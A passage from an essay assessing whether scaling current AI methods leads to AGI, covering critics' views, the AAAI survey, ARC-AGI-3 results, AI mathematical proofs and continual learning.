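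The two quantities are hard to compare because most of what the eyes take in is nearly identical to what they took in a moment earlier, whereas text is people's summary of what matters. Children born blind develop general intelligence without any of this visual data, though they do touch and move things. Leading models also train on images and other data, so a limit on text alone wouldn't necessarily apply to them.

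LeCun's examples from everyday life are more convincing. In Seoul in October, he pointed out that teenagers learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere without help (IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026)). French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him as saying that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video from industrial sensors. This weakness with the physical world matters a great deal if AGI has to do physical work, as OpenAI's charter implies, and less if it only has to work at a computer.

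One of LeCun's older arguments has failed. In talks in 2023, he reasoned that errors accumulate from token to token, so a long answer is almost certain to go off course. Models now write very long programs and proofs that work. The argument assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but a model can notice a mistake and correct it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", mainly because models generalise much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but has worse prospects than a classmate who did well after 100 hours. He wants systems that can learn a job while doing it. He clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important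 would still be missing.

Demis Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chairman, expects AGI sooner than he used to but still thinks something is missing. In October he expected it within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in 2026. In a talk at MIT, broadcast on 3 December and summarised by the Chinese site Huxiu, he said that models still make mistakes on basic problems and can't come up with an original hypothesis of the quality of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In April he called compute the biggest bottleneck, according to the Chinese news site The Paper. The two views are compatible if researchers need compute to find the missing pieces.

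*被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a test for originality that Hassabis has proposed. A developer would give a model only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and see whether it could work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. A pass would be extraordinary, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Nearly every human physicist would also fail, and the model might fail for lack of training data, since far less text survives from before 1901 than frontier models train on.

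Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, thinks models that learn statistical patterns will remain unreliable, making things up and failing on unfamiliar cases, unless developers combine them with explicit rules and symbols. When Jensen Huang announced on 6 September that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

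Marcus has also bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI will not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. Forrester complains that several of them look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. That is fair, since hardly any people could do them, but Marcus at least fixed his list in advance.

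| Critic | Missing ability | What would count against the critic |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Predicting how the physical world responds to actions | A language model that can drive anywhere or do unfamiliar housework |
| Sutskever | Generalising from little experience and learning on the job | A model that learns a new job from about as much practice as a person needs |
| Hassabis | Consistency and original hypotheses | A model that derives Einstein's 1905 results from earlier knowledge |
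| Marcus | Reliability, especially on unfamiliar cases | Success at eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 |

Hassabis and Marcus proposed their own tests, while the other two rows follow from the examples LeCun and Sutskever use.

### The AAAI survey

Critics of scaling often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. TechSpot reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. In *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, Landymore took this to mean that the industry was paying for a dead end.

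AAAI (2025) published the results in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. Just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, with about 55% choosing reasoning and 31% choosing embodied AI (robots and other systems with a body), so the 76% probably covers only those who chose AGI. University researchers have less access to frontier models and may resent the money spent on them, though they have less reason than company staff to talk up scaling.

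The question concerned "scaling up current AI approaches", not whether AGI is near, so Hassabis could have answered "unlikely" and still have expected AGI within a few years. The Decoder lists what the society's panel of 24 experts found lacking: long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past events and causal reasoning. Genewein and colleagues consider much the same list as additions to the present approach.

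The survey is also old, taken when the best models could finish tasks of about an hour and reasoning models had only just appeared. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. That forecast looks wrong now, unless one counts as symbolic the programs that models write and the software that checks their proofs. Nobody seems to have asked a similar group the same question since.

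### What ARC-AGI-3 shows

In December 2025 François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, still thought that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization" (Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*). In March 2026 his foundation, ARC Prize, released ARC-AGI-3, which tests for such generalization with 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so wasted actions lower it even if the player wins.

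People could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but models did very poorly. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows later scores in two setups. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, it also keeps its earlier reasoning and summarises the conversation when that gets too long. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For November, the best scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and the standard scores from Mowshowitz.

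| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% | not available |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3%, on public games only |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Some of the gain came from better memory alone. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the original setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually its oldest moves as well. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarise its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens it wrote to a sixth. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. The software company Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus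 5 scored 99.95% when run with the company's own software, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The company has a product to sell, and it may have used different games, since ARC Prize keeps many of them secret.

Training made a large difference too. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, eight weeks after GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and "big bets" on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not separate their effects. Astra also has the highest estimated training compute of any model, so scale may well have helped. Smaller models have scored much lower, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%, although both do fairly well on the previous version of the test. Developers may also have trained newer models on similar games once they knew about the test, which would raise scores without improving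 general ability as much.

More inference compute partly substituted for memory. In the standard setup, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. In the adapted setup, it scored 98.0% and 98.6%. So the improvement on this test came from both scale and methods, and one of the methods was very simple.

The results count against the view that current systems cannot learn new things efficiently. In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure. Astra also wrote compact rules for how each game worked and used them to plan. These rules are a kind of world model, which a language model built without LeCun's methods.

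But these games are tiny worlds where the rules never change, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal. ARC Prize writes that the test doesn't represent the complexity of the real world and that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for announcing the AGI era on the basis of the 99.9% score. The games are also too short to require lasting learning. Astra keeps what it learns in its notes and context, and playing the games doesn't change its parameters.

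### What AI's mathematical results show

AI's results in mathematics are harder to dismiss as skill at puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks. In October 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem grows exponentially with its size. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

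These results rule out the view that language models can only recombine what they have read. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis required an algorithm that most experts believed did not exist, and Anthropic reported that Claude found the core of it with no human input. Hassabis's complaint still holds in a narrower form, because people had posed all of these problems, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not show that a model would have thought of the hypothesis.

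Success is still uneven. On a set of 68 hard mathematical problems, GPT-6 Astra solved two in the main run, at costs of $218 and $247. Further attempts raised the number solved to five and the total cost to over $220,000.

Because a program can check a proof, developers can also use compute to make up for unreliability. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem in one attempt, and attempts are independent. In 300 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, and a reliable checker can identify it. A lawyer in court or a manager closing a factory gets one attempt, and no program can confirm beforehand that it is the right one. Marcus's point about reliability is therefore compatible with even impressive proofs.

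It is unclear how much scale contributed to these results. OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models for some of them, and have not published experiments that separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better reinforcement learning or more compute per problem. Genewein and colleagues note that the most ambitious runs are still very expensive, so compute certainly contributed.

### Whether better memory would be enough

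Continual learning is the missing ability that is hardest to fit into the present approach. An employee remembers last year's failed project and gets better at the job, while a model starts each task with the parameters it was released with, plus whatever notes and documents it can read.

Amodei doubts that this will hold AI back. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, he suggested that broad training and a long context might be enough, since a model can learn a good deal from a million tokens of context. If a person reads and hears 40,000 tokens' worth of words in a working day, a million tokens cover five working weeks. After that, a model has to rely on summaries, which may leave out a detail that matters a year later. METR found that outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to repair its software, which suggests how much long experience can help.

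Groups of agents might get around part of the problem. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) think AGI may arrive through societies of agents rather than as one general-purpose model. A company keeps much of its knowledge in files, routines and specialised staff, and a society of agents could do the same. However, human groups benefit from members who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether many copies of one model would gain as much from working together.

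A convincing test would put a system in an unfamiliar job for a year and measure whether it improved as much as a new employee. If it did so with notes, retrieval and longer context, the broad version of current methods would pass the test that Sutskever's argument implies. If it levelled off after a few weeks, more chips would help mainly by making possible the experiments that might produce a better way to learn, whether people or AI agents ran them.
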